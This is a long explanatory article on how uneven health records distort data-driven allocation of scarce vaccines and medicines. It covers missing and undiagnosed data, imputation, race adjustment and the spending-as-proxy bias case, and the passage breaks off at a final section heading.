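# Fairness in data-driven allocation of scarce vaccines and medicines when health records are uneven

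## How scarce vaccines and medicines are allocated, and where models come in

Allocation in health care means deciding who receives a vaccine, medicine or other resource when there is too little for everyone who could benefit. Emanuel and Persad (2023), in *The shared ethical framework to allocate scarce medical resources*, judge that nothing in the past hundred years, including the scarcity of penicillin and dialysis, made that decision necessary for more people than COVID-19 did. They expect countries to ration vaccines against mpox, malaria and cholera as well. Shortages of ordinary medicines are chronic. *The prediction of essential medicine demand using machine learning and traditional methods*, a study of a supply hub in Gondar, Ethiopia, reports that one third of the world's people lack reliable access to essential medicines. It cites work from Ghana and Uganda in which health facilities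 often ran out of some medicines while large quantities of others expired, partly because of poor estimates of need.

Health ministries, hospitals and international agencies decide how to allocate scarce vaccines and medicines. Some now use an allocation model, which is a statistical or rule-based procedure that turns data about people or places into a priority or a quantity of supply. According to Aristegui Noticias' *Gobierno de México usará IA para mejorar fallas en distribución de medicamentos* (2026), Mexico's government plans an AI-supported system for distributing the roughly 3 billion items that more than 1,000 hospitals and nearly 15,000 health centres use each year. It expects the first improvements from January 2027.

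Some allocation models are fixed formulas. A committee chooses the criteria in advance, and anyone with the right facts can work out a person's place by hand. The United Kingdom set its order for COVID-19 vaccination this way. Residents of care homes for older adults and their carers came first, followed by people aged 80 and over and frontline health and social-care workers, then progressively younger age groups. Stanford Medicine also used a fixed formula to rank its own staff in December 2020. Other models are learned from data. Software searches past records for the combination of characteristics that best predicts an outcome, and nobody sets the weights by hand. Knowledge at Wharton's *Transforming health care logistics with low cost AI* describes a learned model in Sierra Leone that forecasts each facility's needs so that the government can divide its stock.

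Uneven records, in which the coverage, completeness or accuracy of health data differs between groups or places, can distort allocation under both fixed formulas and learned models. If no doctor has recorded a woman's kidney disease, she gets no points for it under a fixed formula and no added risk from a learned model. Gaps in the old records also affect the weights a learned model uses. But even a formula with sensible weights can send supply to the wrong people if the facts it needs are missing for some of them.

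### From the record to the delivered dose

An allocation runs through five steps, whatever the product:

1. Clinics, insurers, laboratories and statistical offices collect records.
2. A model uses the records to predict a person's risk or a place's demand. Under a fixed formula, the score takes the place of the prediction.
3. An allocation rule turns the predictions into decisions, within the limit of supply.
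4. Warehouses, drivers and clinics get the goods to people.
5. Staff record what people used, and those records feed the next round.

The second and third steps, prediction and the allocation rule, can fail separately. The rule determines who gets a dose, so two authorities with identical predictions will serve different people if one treats the patients with the highest scores first and the other minimises total unmet demand. *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) states the budget limit that any such rule must respect. The sum of *c*ᵢ*d*ᵢ over all patients may not exceed the budget *Q*, where *c*ᵢ is the cost of supplying patient *i* and *d*ᵢ is the decision about that patient. In the paper's experiments, which draw on the records of 48,784 patients, groups of 5,000 compete for one type of care, and *Q* is 30% of the cost of supplying the whole group.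 If a vaccine costs the same for everyone, the constraint is simply a limit on the number of doses.

Poor delivery can undo a sound allocation decision. Emanuel and Persad criticise what they call passive allocation of COVID-19 vaccines, which left eligible people to book and travel to appointments themselves and so widened existing disparities. In Mexico, problems begin earlier in the supply chain. Aristegui Noticias reported that no system yet tracks each medicine from the warehouse to the pharmacy, and President Claudia Sheinbaum spoke of medicines that sit in a warehouse and never reach the health centre.

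Errors can also feed back into later forecasts. A clinic that runs out of an antimalarial in the second week of March will record few doses dispensed that month. Unless someone corrects for the stockout, the April forecast will start from a figure that is too low.

### Ranking patients and dividing stock between places

Authorities allocate scarce vaccines and medicines at two levels. They rank people, as when a hospital chooses which patients get the first courses of an antiviral, and they divide stock between places such as districts, clinics or whole countries. In its values framework for COVID-19 vaccination, the World Health Organization (WHO, 2020) uses "allocation" for division between countries and "prioritization" for ranking groups within a country. Computer scientists use "allocation" for both levels, and Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, distinguish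 individual-level from unit-level allocation, where a unit may be a geographic area or a demographic cluster. Most vaccines pass through both levels, as when a ministry splits a shipment among districts and a clinic then decides whom to vaccinate first.

Ranking individuals can identify a needy person in a comfortable district. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) uses a mathematical model to test whether this does more good than ranking whole units, such as districts. In the model, each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1, and help raises it by a fixed amount, up to a maximum of 1. Individual-level allocation pays for predictions and then helps people in order, starting with the lowest predicted welfare. Unit-level allocation spends nothing on predictions and helps units in order, starting with those that have the smallest share of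 well-off people, until the money runs out.

For units spread evenly around the average, with everyone in a chosen unit receiving help, the model guarantees unit-level allocation at least this share of the greatest benefit the budget could buy:

1 − ρ + *g*ρ(1 − *B*/*C*)

Here ρ is the share of the population that is well off, *B* is the budget, *C* is the cost of helping everyone, and *g* measures how much the units differ, with 0 meaning they are all alike. Suppose half the population is well off and the budget would cover a fifth of the population. With very unequal units (*g* = 0.8), the guarantee is 82%. If predictions use a fifth of the budget, as in Shirali and colleagues' illustrations, even flawless ranking of individuals reaches only 80%. With similar units (*g* = 0.2), the guarantee drops to 58%, and ranking individuals is the safer choice. Shirali and colleagues found the same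 pattern when they used household income in American school districts as a stand-in for welfare. Targeting whole districts did better around Los Angeles and in New York, where districts differ greatly, while ranking individuals did better in Utah.

Jacobsen and Kohli extended the model and found that unit-level allocation also becomes more favourable when budgets are small, data are expensive and individual welfare is hard to predict. *Who Pays the RENT?* (2025), which deals with help for tenants at risk of eviction, raises the serious objection that outreach to whole neighbourhoods is wasteful when the event is rare, because most people in even the worst neighbourhood will never face it. Under the formula above, if one person in twenty needs help and the budget covers one in twenty, the widest even spread of units guarantees only about 10% of the possible benefit. Severe illness is rare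 in most populations, so the objection is strong for a costly drug but weaker for a childhood vaccine that nearly every child in a district should have.

The comparison also depends on the unit statistics, which Shirali and colleagues first assume are known at no cost. They later show that an authority can estimate them at low cost from noisy measurements. Missing measurements are a more serious problem than noisy ones, for example when a district's sickest residents never reach a clinic.

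### The records and the people missing from them

Hospital and general-practice records are the richest source for ranking patients because they hold diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, but they cover only people who have sought care. *Smarter healthcare, unequal outcomes?* (2026), an article on southern Africa that Gavi, the vaccine alliance, republished from The Conversation, identifies patients in rural and poorly resourced communities as the most likely to be under-represented. They have less access to care, and their records become fragmented when they move between facilities or provinces whose systems do not connect. The underlying research is a conceptual framework that explains how people drop out of the data but does not measure how many do.

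Insurance claims are attractive for training models because they cover large populations in a standard format. But because claims are bills, they leave out people without insurance, care that nobody billed for, and illnesses that went untreated.

Monthly reports from health facilities are the usual basis for dividing stock between places. Staff count visits, doses given and stock left, and in most African countries they enter the totals in a program called DHIS2. The reports describe facilities, not individual people. They leave out people who never came, private clinics and drug shops often file nothing, and a month without a report can look like a month without patients. In Ethiopia, health facilities estimate their own needs for the year and the national supply service adds these up at regional hubs, so a poor estimate at one health centre becomes part of the hub's total.

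Disease surveillance counts notified cases, usually confirmed by a laboratory. An area with few tests therefore reports few cases, even if the disease is common there. Censuses supply the denominators, including each health facility's catchment population, which is the number of people it is expected to serve. A census can miss nomadic families, residents of informal settlements and migrants without papers, and it goes out of date as people move.

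The same people are often missing from several of these sources. A family that has fled to the edge of a city may have no insurance, no regular clinic and no record in the last census. Adding a second dataset may still leave them out.

### What an allocation is meant to achieve

An authority has to decide what its supply should achieve before any model can help. Emanuel and Persad compared the guidance that governments and experts wrote during the pandemic and found five values behind it: maximising benefit and preventing harm, mitigating disadvantage, equal moral concern, reciprocity towards people who have already borne burdens, and instrumental value, which is the reason for protecting nurses so that they can protect others. They hold that no single value is enough. *Drug Shortage and Ethical Issues* uses the same list for medicine shortages. WHO's framework has six principles and twelve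 objectives, and it does not rank the objectives by importance.

Four aims are common in practice: averting the most deaths, serving the greatest need first, giving equal shares and reducing existing disadvantage. In a hypothetical case, three people want the last dose of a vaccine.

- Ana is 86 and frail. Of 1,000 people like her, 100 would die without the vaccine, and because her immune system responds weakly it would save 30 of them.
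- Boris is 70. Of 1,000 people like him, 50 would die and the vaccine would save 45.
- Carla is 45 and drives a bus in a poor district with no doctor. Of 1,000 people like her, 10 would die and the vaccine would save 9.

An authority that wants to avert the most deaths gives the dose to Boris. If it prioritises need, defined as the risk of dying untreated, it chooses Ana. If it wants to reduce existing disadvantage, it has a reason to choose Carla, and equal shares would mean drawing lots. Better predictions won't settle the choice, because these aims conflict even if all three sets of numbers are exactly right. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes the same problem in transplant medicine, where favouring the worst-off often conflicts with maximising total benefit.

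These aims also conflict when vaccines are shared among countries. COVAX, the international scheme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, proposed to allocate doses in proportion to population, a form of equal shares. Emanuel and Persad, who had argued for allocation by disease burden, object that this treats a country in the middle of a surge the same as one with hardly any cases.

*Equity considerations in COVID-19 vaccine allocation modelling* (Rumpler and Lipsitch, 2024) reviewed the modelling literature, which tends to contrast models that aim to cut transmission and put younger adults first with models that aim to cut deaths and put older people first. Several studies, however, found little or no conflict between saving lives and reducing disparities, because disadvantaged groups often had higher death rates. The evidence is thin, since a search that returned 251 papers and a follow-up citation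 search yielded only 12 that reported results by subgroup.

One of the 12, a study of the United States, found that vaccinating older people before front-line workers saved more lives in every racial and ethnic group, even though fewer doses went to non-White people. The study counted only the direct protection of vaccinated people, not any reduction in spread. Still, it shows that a group can get fewer doses and lose fewer lives, so an authority has to say whether it is trying to even out doses or deaths.

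### Target, proxy, calibration and true positive rate

The target is the recorded quantity that a model is trained to predict, such as a hospital admission within a year or the number of malaria treatments a clinic will dispense next month. Often no dataset contains what an authority cares about, so the authority uses a proxy, which is a recorded quantity used in its place. The best-known example is the use of healthcare spending as a proxy for illness. Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024), in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, call the resulting error label bias and warn that a model trained on spending may give too little to groups who have had less access to care.

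Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual risk. If a model predicts a 10% risk of severe illness for each of 1,000 people and about 100 of them fall severely ill, it is well calibrated for those people.

The true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of people in need whom the allocation reaches. Suppose a town of 1,000 has 200 doses, and 100 of its residents will become severely ill. If 60 of those 100 are vaccinated, the true positive rate is 60%. Supply limits the rate, so with only 50 doses, even a perfect ranking could reach at most 50%. Formal fairness criteria address whether the rate should be the same in every group.

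Both measures need a list of who was actually ill, and that list usually comes from the same records used to train the model. Imagine two districts that each have 100 people with a severe infection. In the first, 90 of them reach a hospital and enter the records, but in the second only 40 do. A model trained on hospital records predicts 90 and 40 cases, and next year's records show the same numbers, so the calibration check finds no error. If the ministry divides 65 courses of treatment in proportion to the forecast, the first district gets 45 and the second gets 20, although the same number of people are ill in each.

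## How gaps in health records distort predicted need

In the example of the two districts, the forecast left out sick people who never reached a hospital. But people who do reach one can also look healthier on file than they are. A doctor may not have diagnosed their condition, staff may have left a field blank, or their history may be too short or scattered to separate high risk from low. These four faults affect predictions in different ways, and a repair for one may not help with another.

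### People absent from the data

An authority that works from a list of registered patients will miss anyone who is not on it. Sometimes the authority has an unregistered person's name and age from another source, such as a booking system, and the model scores an otherwise empty record. That score is likely to be too low, because healthy young adults also tend to have records with no diagnoses, prescriptions or visits.

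Gaps in health records also distort a model's weights. A model trained on people with regular care learns to predict illness from the records that care produces, such as repeat prescriptions and follow-up tests. A woman with the same disease who has been to an emergency department once has few such records, so the model may underestimate her need.

Researchers often remove more people when they clean the data, for example by keeping only complete records or only patients with an unbroken history. This tends to exclude people who move often or struggle to get appointments. *Incomplete Family History and Meeting Algorithmic Criteria for Genetic Evaluation* examined this problem in 157,207 patients of two American health systems, using software that picks out candidates for genetic evaluation of hereditary cancer. Random gaps made no difference to which patients the software identified. When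 the gaps were systematic, leaving out the incomplete records made the software more likely to identify older patients.

Someone has to find the people missing from health records, because no calculation on those records can add them. Mobile clinics do this in South Africa, where Gavi reports that one tuberculosis screening programme had covered more than 450,000 people by December 2024. An authority can also use population figures to correct a district's forecast, but those figures don't show which residents are ill.

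### Conditions never diagnosed

When a patient's record has no diagnosis code for a condition, analysts usually assume the patient does not have it. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* points out that this gives every patient a definite status, whether or not it is correct. The record of a patient with an undiagnosed condition therefore looks complete.

UK Biobank, a research project that enrolled about half a million British volunteers between 2006 and 2010, offers a rare way to count people whose illnesses are missing from their medical records, because it tested every participant's blood whether or not a doctor saw a reason to. Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, compared the test results with the medical records of 186,449 participants. Among those with blood sugar in the diabetes range, 19% had no record of the condition. The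 figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Within five years, 81% of the missing diabetes cases had appeared in the records, but only 31% of the missing anaemia cases had. A single abnormal result is not a diagnosis, and doctors may have decided that some borderline values did not warrant one. Yet even after two abnormal results in general practice, at least 90 days apart, only 24% of the people with anaemia had a recorded diagnosis or treatment within a year.

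In a simple example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 whose chronic condition puts them at high risk of severe illness. The records contain the diagnosis for 90% of these people in group A and 50% in group B, and the model flags everyone with a recorded diagnosis. The authority has 200 doses and draws lots among the people flagged.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at high risk | 200 | 200 |
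| People flagged | 180 | 100 |
| Doses received (expected) | 129 | 71 |
| Share of high-risk people reached | 64% | 36% |
| Unflagged people who are at high risk | 20 of 820 (2.4%) | 100 of 900 (11.1%) |

Every flag is correct, and the lottery treats everyone in it alike. But a model without information about group membership gives all 1,720 unflagged people the same 7% chance of being at high risk, which is far too high for group A and too low for group B.

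Adding group membership to the model corrects both figures but doesn't change who gets the 200 doses, because all 280 flagged people still rank above unflagged people in B, who have an 11.1% chance of having the condition. The correction affects allocation only if there are more than 280 doses. With 380, the corrected model would give the last 100 to unflagged people in B and reach about 11 more people at high risk, compared with 7 if the authority drew lots among all the unflagged. Testing would help even with 200 doses, because one in nine unflagged people in B has the condition, and testing 90 of them would find about ten people who could join the draw.

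The correction also depends on knowing how many cases the records miss. Jeong and colleagues had that information and used it to measure how much worse a model performs when trained on recorded diagnoses. They trained one version of a model on those diagnoses and another on the blood results, then used each to select people with no diagnosis for testing. With enough tests for the highest-scoring 10%, the version trained on diagnoses identified 23% to 29% fewer people with values in the disease range than the other version, depending on the condition.

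For diabetes, the whole difference between the two versions came from non-white participants. The version trained on diagnoses found 32% of the unrecorded cases among them, and the version trained on blood results found 89%. The second version did this by selecting 74% of all non-white participants without a diagnosis, of whom only about 3% had a blood result in the diabetes range. Part of the difference may also come from the blood test, which can give higher results in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar.

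Health records can be more complete for disadvantaged groups than for others. Among people with anaemia, Jeong and colleagues found the condition on file for 57% of non-white participants compared with 36% of white participants, and for 45% of the most deprived fifth compared with 34% of the least deprived. The severity of the anaemia did not explain the later differences in how quickly doctors recorded it. An authority that assumed records were less complete in poor districts would have adjusted its estimates of need in the wrong direction.

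Few health services have blood results for everybody. Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, instead estimate the missing diagnoses from records of testing. They assume that patients move from no kidney disease to early and then late disease, never backwards, and that only a test reveals it. Early disease has no symptoms, so whether it is found depends on how often doctors test that kind of patient, while late disease is soon diagnosed. Their model infers how many early cases remain undiagnosed from the pattern of tests and the stage at diagnosis. It then estimates how many diagnoses there would be if doctors tested everyone as often as a well-monitored reference group.

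They applied this to 123,460 UK Biobank participants, among whom people with diabetes had about ten times the odds of a urine test in any six-month period. A standard model underestimated kidney disease in people without diabetes, with 1.55 cases for every case it predicted. Removing sex, ethnicity and deprivation from the model left this ratio at 1.55, but training on the corrected data lowered it to 1.01. The 1.01 overstates the improvement, because the same correction supplied some of the cases used in the check. Their simulations are better evidence because the true cases are known. In the simulations, the ratio in the under-tested group fell from 1.34 to 1.01, but only to 1.20 when the simulated test missed 5% to 10% of cases.

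### Fields left blank

Unlike a missing diagnosis, a missing blood pressure reading leaves a blank field that an analyst can see. How the analyst can handle the gap depends on why the field is blank.

Values are missing completely at random if the blanks fall by pure chance, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples. The term "missing at random" is confusing, because it means that the chance of a blank depends only on facts the record does contain. Suppose a clinic measures cholesterol mostly in people over 50 but records everyone's age. If people of the same age are otherwise equally likely to get the test, an analyst can estimate the missing values from those of measured people of that age. In symbols, if *X* is the value, *Z* the recorded facts and *O* whether staff entered the value, the condition is

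P(*O* | *X*, *Z*) = P(*O* | *Z*)

Data are missing not at random when a blank depends on the missing value itself or on unrecorded causes tied to it. For example, a man too breathless to travel misses the test that would have shown his heart failure. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* gives two cases from general practice, where staff record smoking status more often for smokers and weight more often for overweight people.

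Nobody can tell from the records alone which condition holds, because checking would require the missing values. Researchers therefore test their methods by deleting known values from data, often in unrealistic ways. *Moving Beyond Medical Statistics*, a systematic review, found that 29 of 46 studies dealt with values missing completely at random, which rarely happens in practice.

The simplest way to handle missing readings is to replace each one with the average. For example, two groups might have the same distribution of blood pressure, a bell curve with a mean of 130 and a standard deviation of 20. If an authority gives priority to anyone above 160, about 67 people in every 1,000 qualify in each group when records are complete. If 10% of readings are missing by chance in one group and 50% in the other, and each is replaced with 130, about 60 people in every 1,000 qualify in the first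 group and 33 in the second.

Replacing missing blood pressure readings with the average understates risk for people whose true pressure is high and overstates it for people whose true pressure is low. When supply is scarce, only the people ranked highest receive treatment, so those with high true values and blank fields lose out. If a share *m* of the values is missing by chance, filling the gaps with the average multiplies the variance of the values by 1 − *m*, so the poorly recorded group ends up bunched in the middle. If the values are missing not at random, the average is wrong as well. It will be too low if the sickest people stay away from the clinic.

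### What imputation and missingness indicators can repair

Imputation means filling in missing values. Better methods predict each missing value from the person's other values, so someone with diabetes and heart disease is assigned a higher blood pressure than average. Many researchers recommend multiple imputation by chained equations, which does this several times with random variation and combines the results. It works well if the values are missing at random and the record contains enough information to predict them.

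Related items tend to be missing from health records together. A record that omits a patient's diabetes, for instance, will usually omit insulin too. Emily Getzen, Qi Long and colleagues simulated such gaps in *Mining for Equitable Health* (2023). Using a map of which medical events go together, they removed varying amounts of information from real records to mimic different levels of access to care. Getzen and Long told Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the gaps harmed predictions more for Black patients than for white patients, notably in models of future hypertension and diabetes. They also said that existing methods, which often ignore the links between items, underestimate the harm. Because the gaps were simulated, the study shows what unequal access could do to a model, but not how large the effect is in a particular hospital.

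The choice of imputation method can change who receives care. In *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2022) used laboratory tests from 36,296 intensive-care patients to predict short-term survival, and assumed that the 30% at highest risk would receive extra care. They filled in missing test results using chained equations, once with and once without the patient's group among the variables. Including the group halved the priority given to Black patients and doubled the gap between them and other patients in the share of high-risk cases missed. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either version, because the two scored 0.738 and 0.742 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

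A missingness indicator is an extra yes-or-no variable that marks a value as blank, so the model can learn what blanks usually mean. In the same intensive-care data, the version with indicators had the highest overall accuracy, 0.786. In simulations, however, Jeanselme and colleagues found that indicators helped when doctors had skipped a test because they expected a normal result, but hurt the disadvantaged group when its members had less access to tests. A blank is a sign of good health in the first case, but may only mean that the laboratory is far away in the second. If the data contain both kinds of blank, a single indicator averages them.

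Teeple (2023), in *Missingness and Equity of Clinical Model Predictive Performance*, found something similar in a model that predicts the risk of death for palliative care. None of the tested methods for handling missing data removed the disparities between Black and white patients. Missing-data indicators produced the largest disparity, which would have directed more palliative care to white patients, though the data came from a single site. Teeple also reduced the gaps in patients' problem lists for an emergency triage model. Predictions improved for both groups, but more for white patients, so fuller records can still widen a disparity.

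Neither tool helps with undiagnosed conditions. If the software has already stored a missing diagnosis code as "no", there is no blank to fill or mark.

### Histories too short or too scattered

A patient who has had plenty of care may still have a thin record because that care was spread over several providers. *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model* explains that most American record systems do not capture care given outside their own network. A model using these records therefore misses diagnoses made in other networks.

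Researchers can measure gaps in health records by asking patients about their own health. Zink, Luan and Chen (2024), in *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, compared the self-reported health of 134,513 participants in All of Us, an American research programme, with their electronic records. More than half had delayed care or had trouble affording it in the past year. For 29 of 37 conditions, this group was more likely than the other participants to report an illness missing from their records. Their records lacked a reported hypertension diagnosis in 47% of cases, compared with 41% for the others. The differences are modest, with records lacking an average of 2.0 reported conditions per person in the first group and 1.7 in the second. They matter more because the first group was also sicker, with higher rates of 14 of the 15 most common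 conditions after adjustment for age.

Across all conditions, poor access lowered the chance that a reported illness appeared in the record by 1 percentage point. The drop was larger, at 2 points, when the researchers looked only at the previous year of records, as many prediction models do.

The three researchers then trained a model to predict new cases of type 2 diabetes within two years. It identified 66% of the cases among people with standard access, 58% among those with cost problems and 57% among those who had delayed care. Adding conditions that patients reported themselves raised the share identified among people with cost problems to 69% and closed most of the gap. But the sample of 52,046 people contained only about 310 new cases, so the gap is less certain than the published margins of error of under one point suggest. The cases also came from the same records, which may miss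 more diabetes in people with poor access.

Sparse health records can distort an allocation even if the predictions are well calibrated. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each have 100 people at 50% risk of severe illness and 900 at about 5.6%, for an average of 10%. In the first group, the records are complete enough for the model to identify the people at high risk. In the second, they are so sparse that the model predicts 10% for everyone. Both sets of predictions are calibrated, but if 100 doses go to the people with the highest predicted risk, the first group gets all of them, even though the second has just as many people at 50% risk.

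In *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings*, Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) call this pattern tail dominance. It means that, for every threshold above some score, the share of the better-recorded group over the threshold is at least as large as the other group's share. In their simulation, when there were places for 1% of the population, the group with the wider spread of scores got a large majority of them. More supply can reverse the pattern. In the example, the next 1,000 doses would all go to the second group, because 10% is more than 5.6%.

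### Using race to correct for poor records

A model given a patient's group can learn to put less weight on facts that staff record unreliably for that group. In the United States, this practice has become part of a larger dispute over race in medical formulas. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) uses a study of colorectal cancer to argue for including race.

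One study followed 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black, for ten years. Black participants more often did not know their family history (7.2%, against 4.4% of white participants) and less often reported a relative with colorectal cancer, although they had the cancer slightly more often themselves. White participants who reported a family history had 1.74 times the odds of colorectal cancer of those who did not. Among Black participants the ratio was 0.98, so a reported family history did not help predict who would get the cancer. *Association of Disparities in Family History and Family Cancer History*, which covered the records of 522,105 primary care patients, also found that the availability of family history differed by sex, race, ethnicity and preferred language.

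A race-blind model that gave family history the same weight for everyone predicted too little risk for Black participants and too much for white ones. A model that included race and let the weight of family history differ by race was better calibrated for both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half it ranked at highest risk, up from 66.1% under the race-blind model. Their share also rose at stricter cut-offs, down to the top 1%. Family history is only a modest part of colorectal risk, so it did not settle the ranking as the flag did in the 200-dose example. The ranking within each group barely improved, so the second model mainly improved the balance between groups.

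Critics object that using race in this way makes a social category look biological and judges individuals by group averages. Race adjustments have also harmed patients before. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes the former practice of raising Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. This made their kidneys look healthier than they were and delayed diagnosis and transplant eligibility.

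Defenders of including race reply that leaving it out also harms people. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* reports the concern that omitting race makes predictions less accurate for all groups and can especially disadvantage minorities. Coots and colleagues argue for judging an algorithm by its effects on people, regardless of its inputs. The two adjustments are quite different by that test, because the kidney formula made Black patients look healthier, while the colorectal model captured risk that the race-blind version had missed.

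Predicted need depends heavily on how well the records capture actual illness. In the example with 200 doses, a model trained on true illness learns that unflagged people in group B are at higher risk than unflagged people in A. If the same model is trained on recorded diagnoses, 18% of A and 10% of B appear ill, so including group membership moves B down the ranking. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) tested this kind of error with medical images by relabelling a quarter of the sick people in one group as healthy. When the groups were hard to tell apart, the models mostly overcame the errors by applying what they had learned from the correctly labelled group. The more easily a model could separate the groups, the more accuracy it lost for the mislabelled one.

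The colorectal study is more reliable than most because its cancer cases came from state registries and death records as well as surveys, and its result held under other definitions of the outcome. A model that predicts diagnoses from clinic records lacks these safeguards and can miss illness that was never recorded. Using spending as a proxy for illness creates the same problem.

Race and ethnicity may also be missing from the records when a model is used. *Bias Delayed*, which used the records of more than 5 million American primary care patients, found that practices often enter this information late. A direct measure of access is a possible substitute, but it brought only a small gain when Zink, Luan and Chen added one to their diabetes model, and only for people who had delayed care. The patients' own reports improved the model far more than the access measure did.

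Race adjustment is therefore a reasonable stopgap where the outcome data are sound. But it raises the estimated risk for every Black patient with no reported family history, including those whose relatives never had cancer. Only better family information can distinguish these patients from those whose relatives had cancer that went unreported. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson present adjustment as a way to cope with deficient data, and call for better data.

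## When recorded use stands in for need

Better data won't help if a model predicts the wrong quantity. A hospital's billing records and a clinic's count of tablets dispensed may be exact, but they measure the care people received rather than the care they needed. They don't show the unmet need of a man who could not take time off for an appointment or a mother who found the pharmacy shelf empty.

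### Spending as a measure of illness

The best-documented case comes from the United States, where Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial model that helped hospitals and insurers choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complex illnesses a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary-care appointments, but are too expensive to offer to everyone. By industry estimates, health systems applied such models to about 200 million people a year.

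The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs but not race, to predict total medical spending the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked primary-care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

The industry's models usually predicted spending. The Society of Actuaries had judged the ten most widely used models by how well they predicted cost, and one aim of the programmes was to save money. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost sums up many health needs in one number, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

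The researchers compared the scores with the health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Test results also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

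Yet the model was well calibrated for cost, which is what it predicted. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had fewer specialist visits and inpatient operations, and more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues considered other explanations, such as transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Whatever the causes, predicting spending accurately meant giving lower scores to people who had received less care for the same illness.

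### What a different target changed

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, again without using race. The models differed only in what they were trained to predict, and each selected the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Black patients among those selected | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
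| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The last two columns give the share of the whole population's costs and conditions that the selected patients accounted for. These shares differed by less than five percentage points between targets, while the share of selected patients who were Black almost doubled. A developer who looked only at predictive performance could easily have treated the three targets as interchangeable.

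The paper's headline figure, a rise in the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation rather than a retrained model. The researchers started with the commercial model's own selection and replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores. Choosing the people with the highest predicted number of chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

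After completing the analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the model's inputs and training method but changed the target to an index that combined health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. Wider rollout was still a goal when the paper appeared, and because the paper does not name the developer, outsiders cannot easily check whether hospitals received the new target. According to *Research Insights*, published by NIHCM, the health-policy foundation that funded the study, the researchers also offered free help to remove bias from other health care algorithms.

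In later work, Coots and colleagues agree that choosing the prediction target carefully can prevent the problem in at least some circumstances, but they show that targets closer to health have faults too. For example, some lung cancer models predict the years of life a person would gain from screening. Black Americans have a lower average life expectancy, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income, so these models may give them lower priority because of social disadvantage. A vaccine programme that ranked people by life-years saved would face the same objection.

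A prediction target can also be too narrow. An early and widely used heart-risk score predicted only coronary heart disease, although Black Americans had higher rates of heart failure. A count of chronic conditions leaves out undiagnosed illness, so if doctors had missed more illness among the hospital's Black patients than among its other patients, the 26.7% share would itself be too low.

A model can satisfy criteria for equal treatment of groups while predicting the wrong quantity, as *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) points out. The paper proposes a test of whether a model predicts what its users intend, and treats failure as a reason to reconsider the problem regardless of the fairness results. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024) re-analysed the care-management case to test whether the existing model could be made both fairer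 and more accurate. Its conclusion changed when it measured accuracy by cost instead of health.

### Combining several targets

A developer can combine several targets. In *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023), Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released. They predicted total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions separately, put the predictions on a common scale and ranked patients by a weighted average. They then searched for the weights that would place the most Black patients in the top 3%. Those weights were 5% on total costs, 0% on avoidable costs and 95% on chronic conditions, and the ranking still captured each outcome reasonably well.

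The study also found that changing the weights on the three targets could alter the decision for nearly 5% of patients, while switching between almost equally accurate models of a single target could alter it for only about 1% to 2%. Choosing the target therefore deserves more of a hospital's time than refining the model.

Still, weights that maximise one group's share do not show that the people selected are most in need. Watson-Daniels and colleagues intend the method for cases where several targets are defensible and none is clearly best. Someone has to justify the weights, and combining the targets won't help if they all undercount the same people. The best evidence for a combined target is the developer's own test, because it measured how ill patients were at each score.

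### When a clinic runs out

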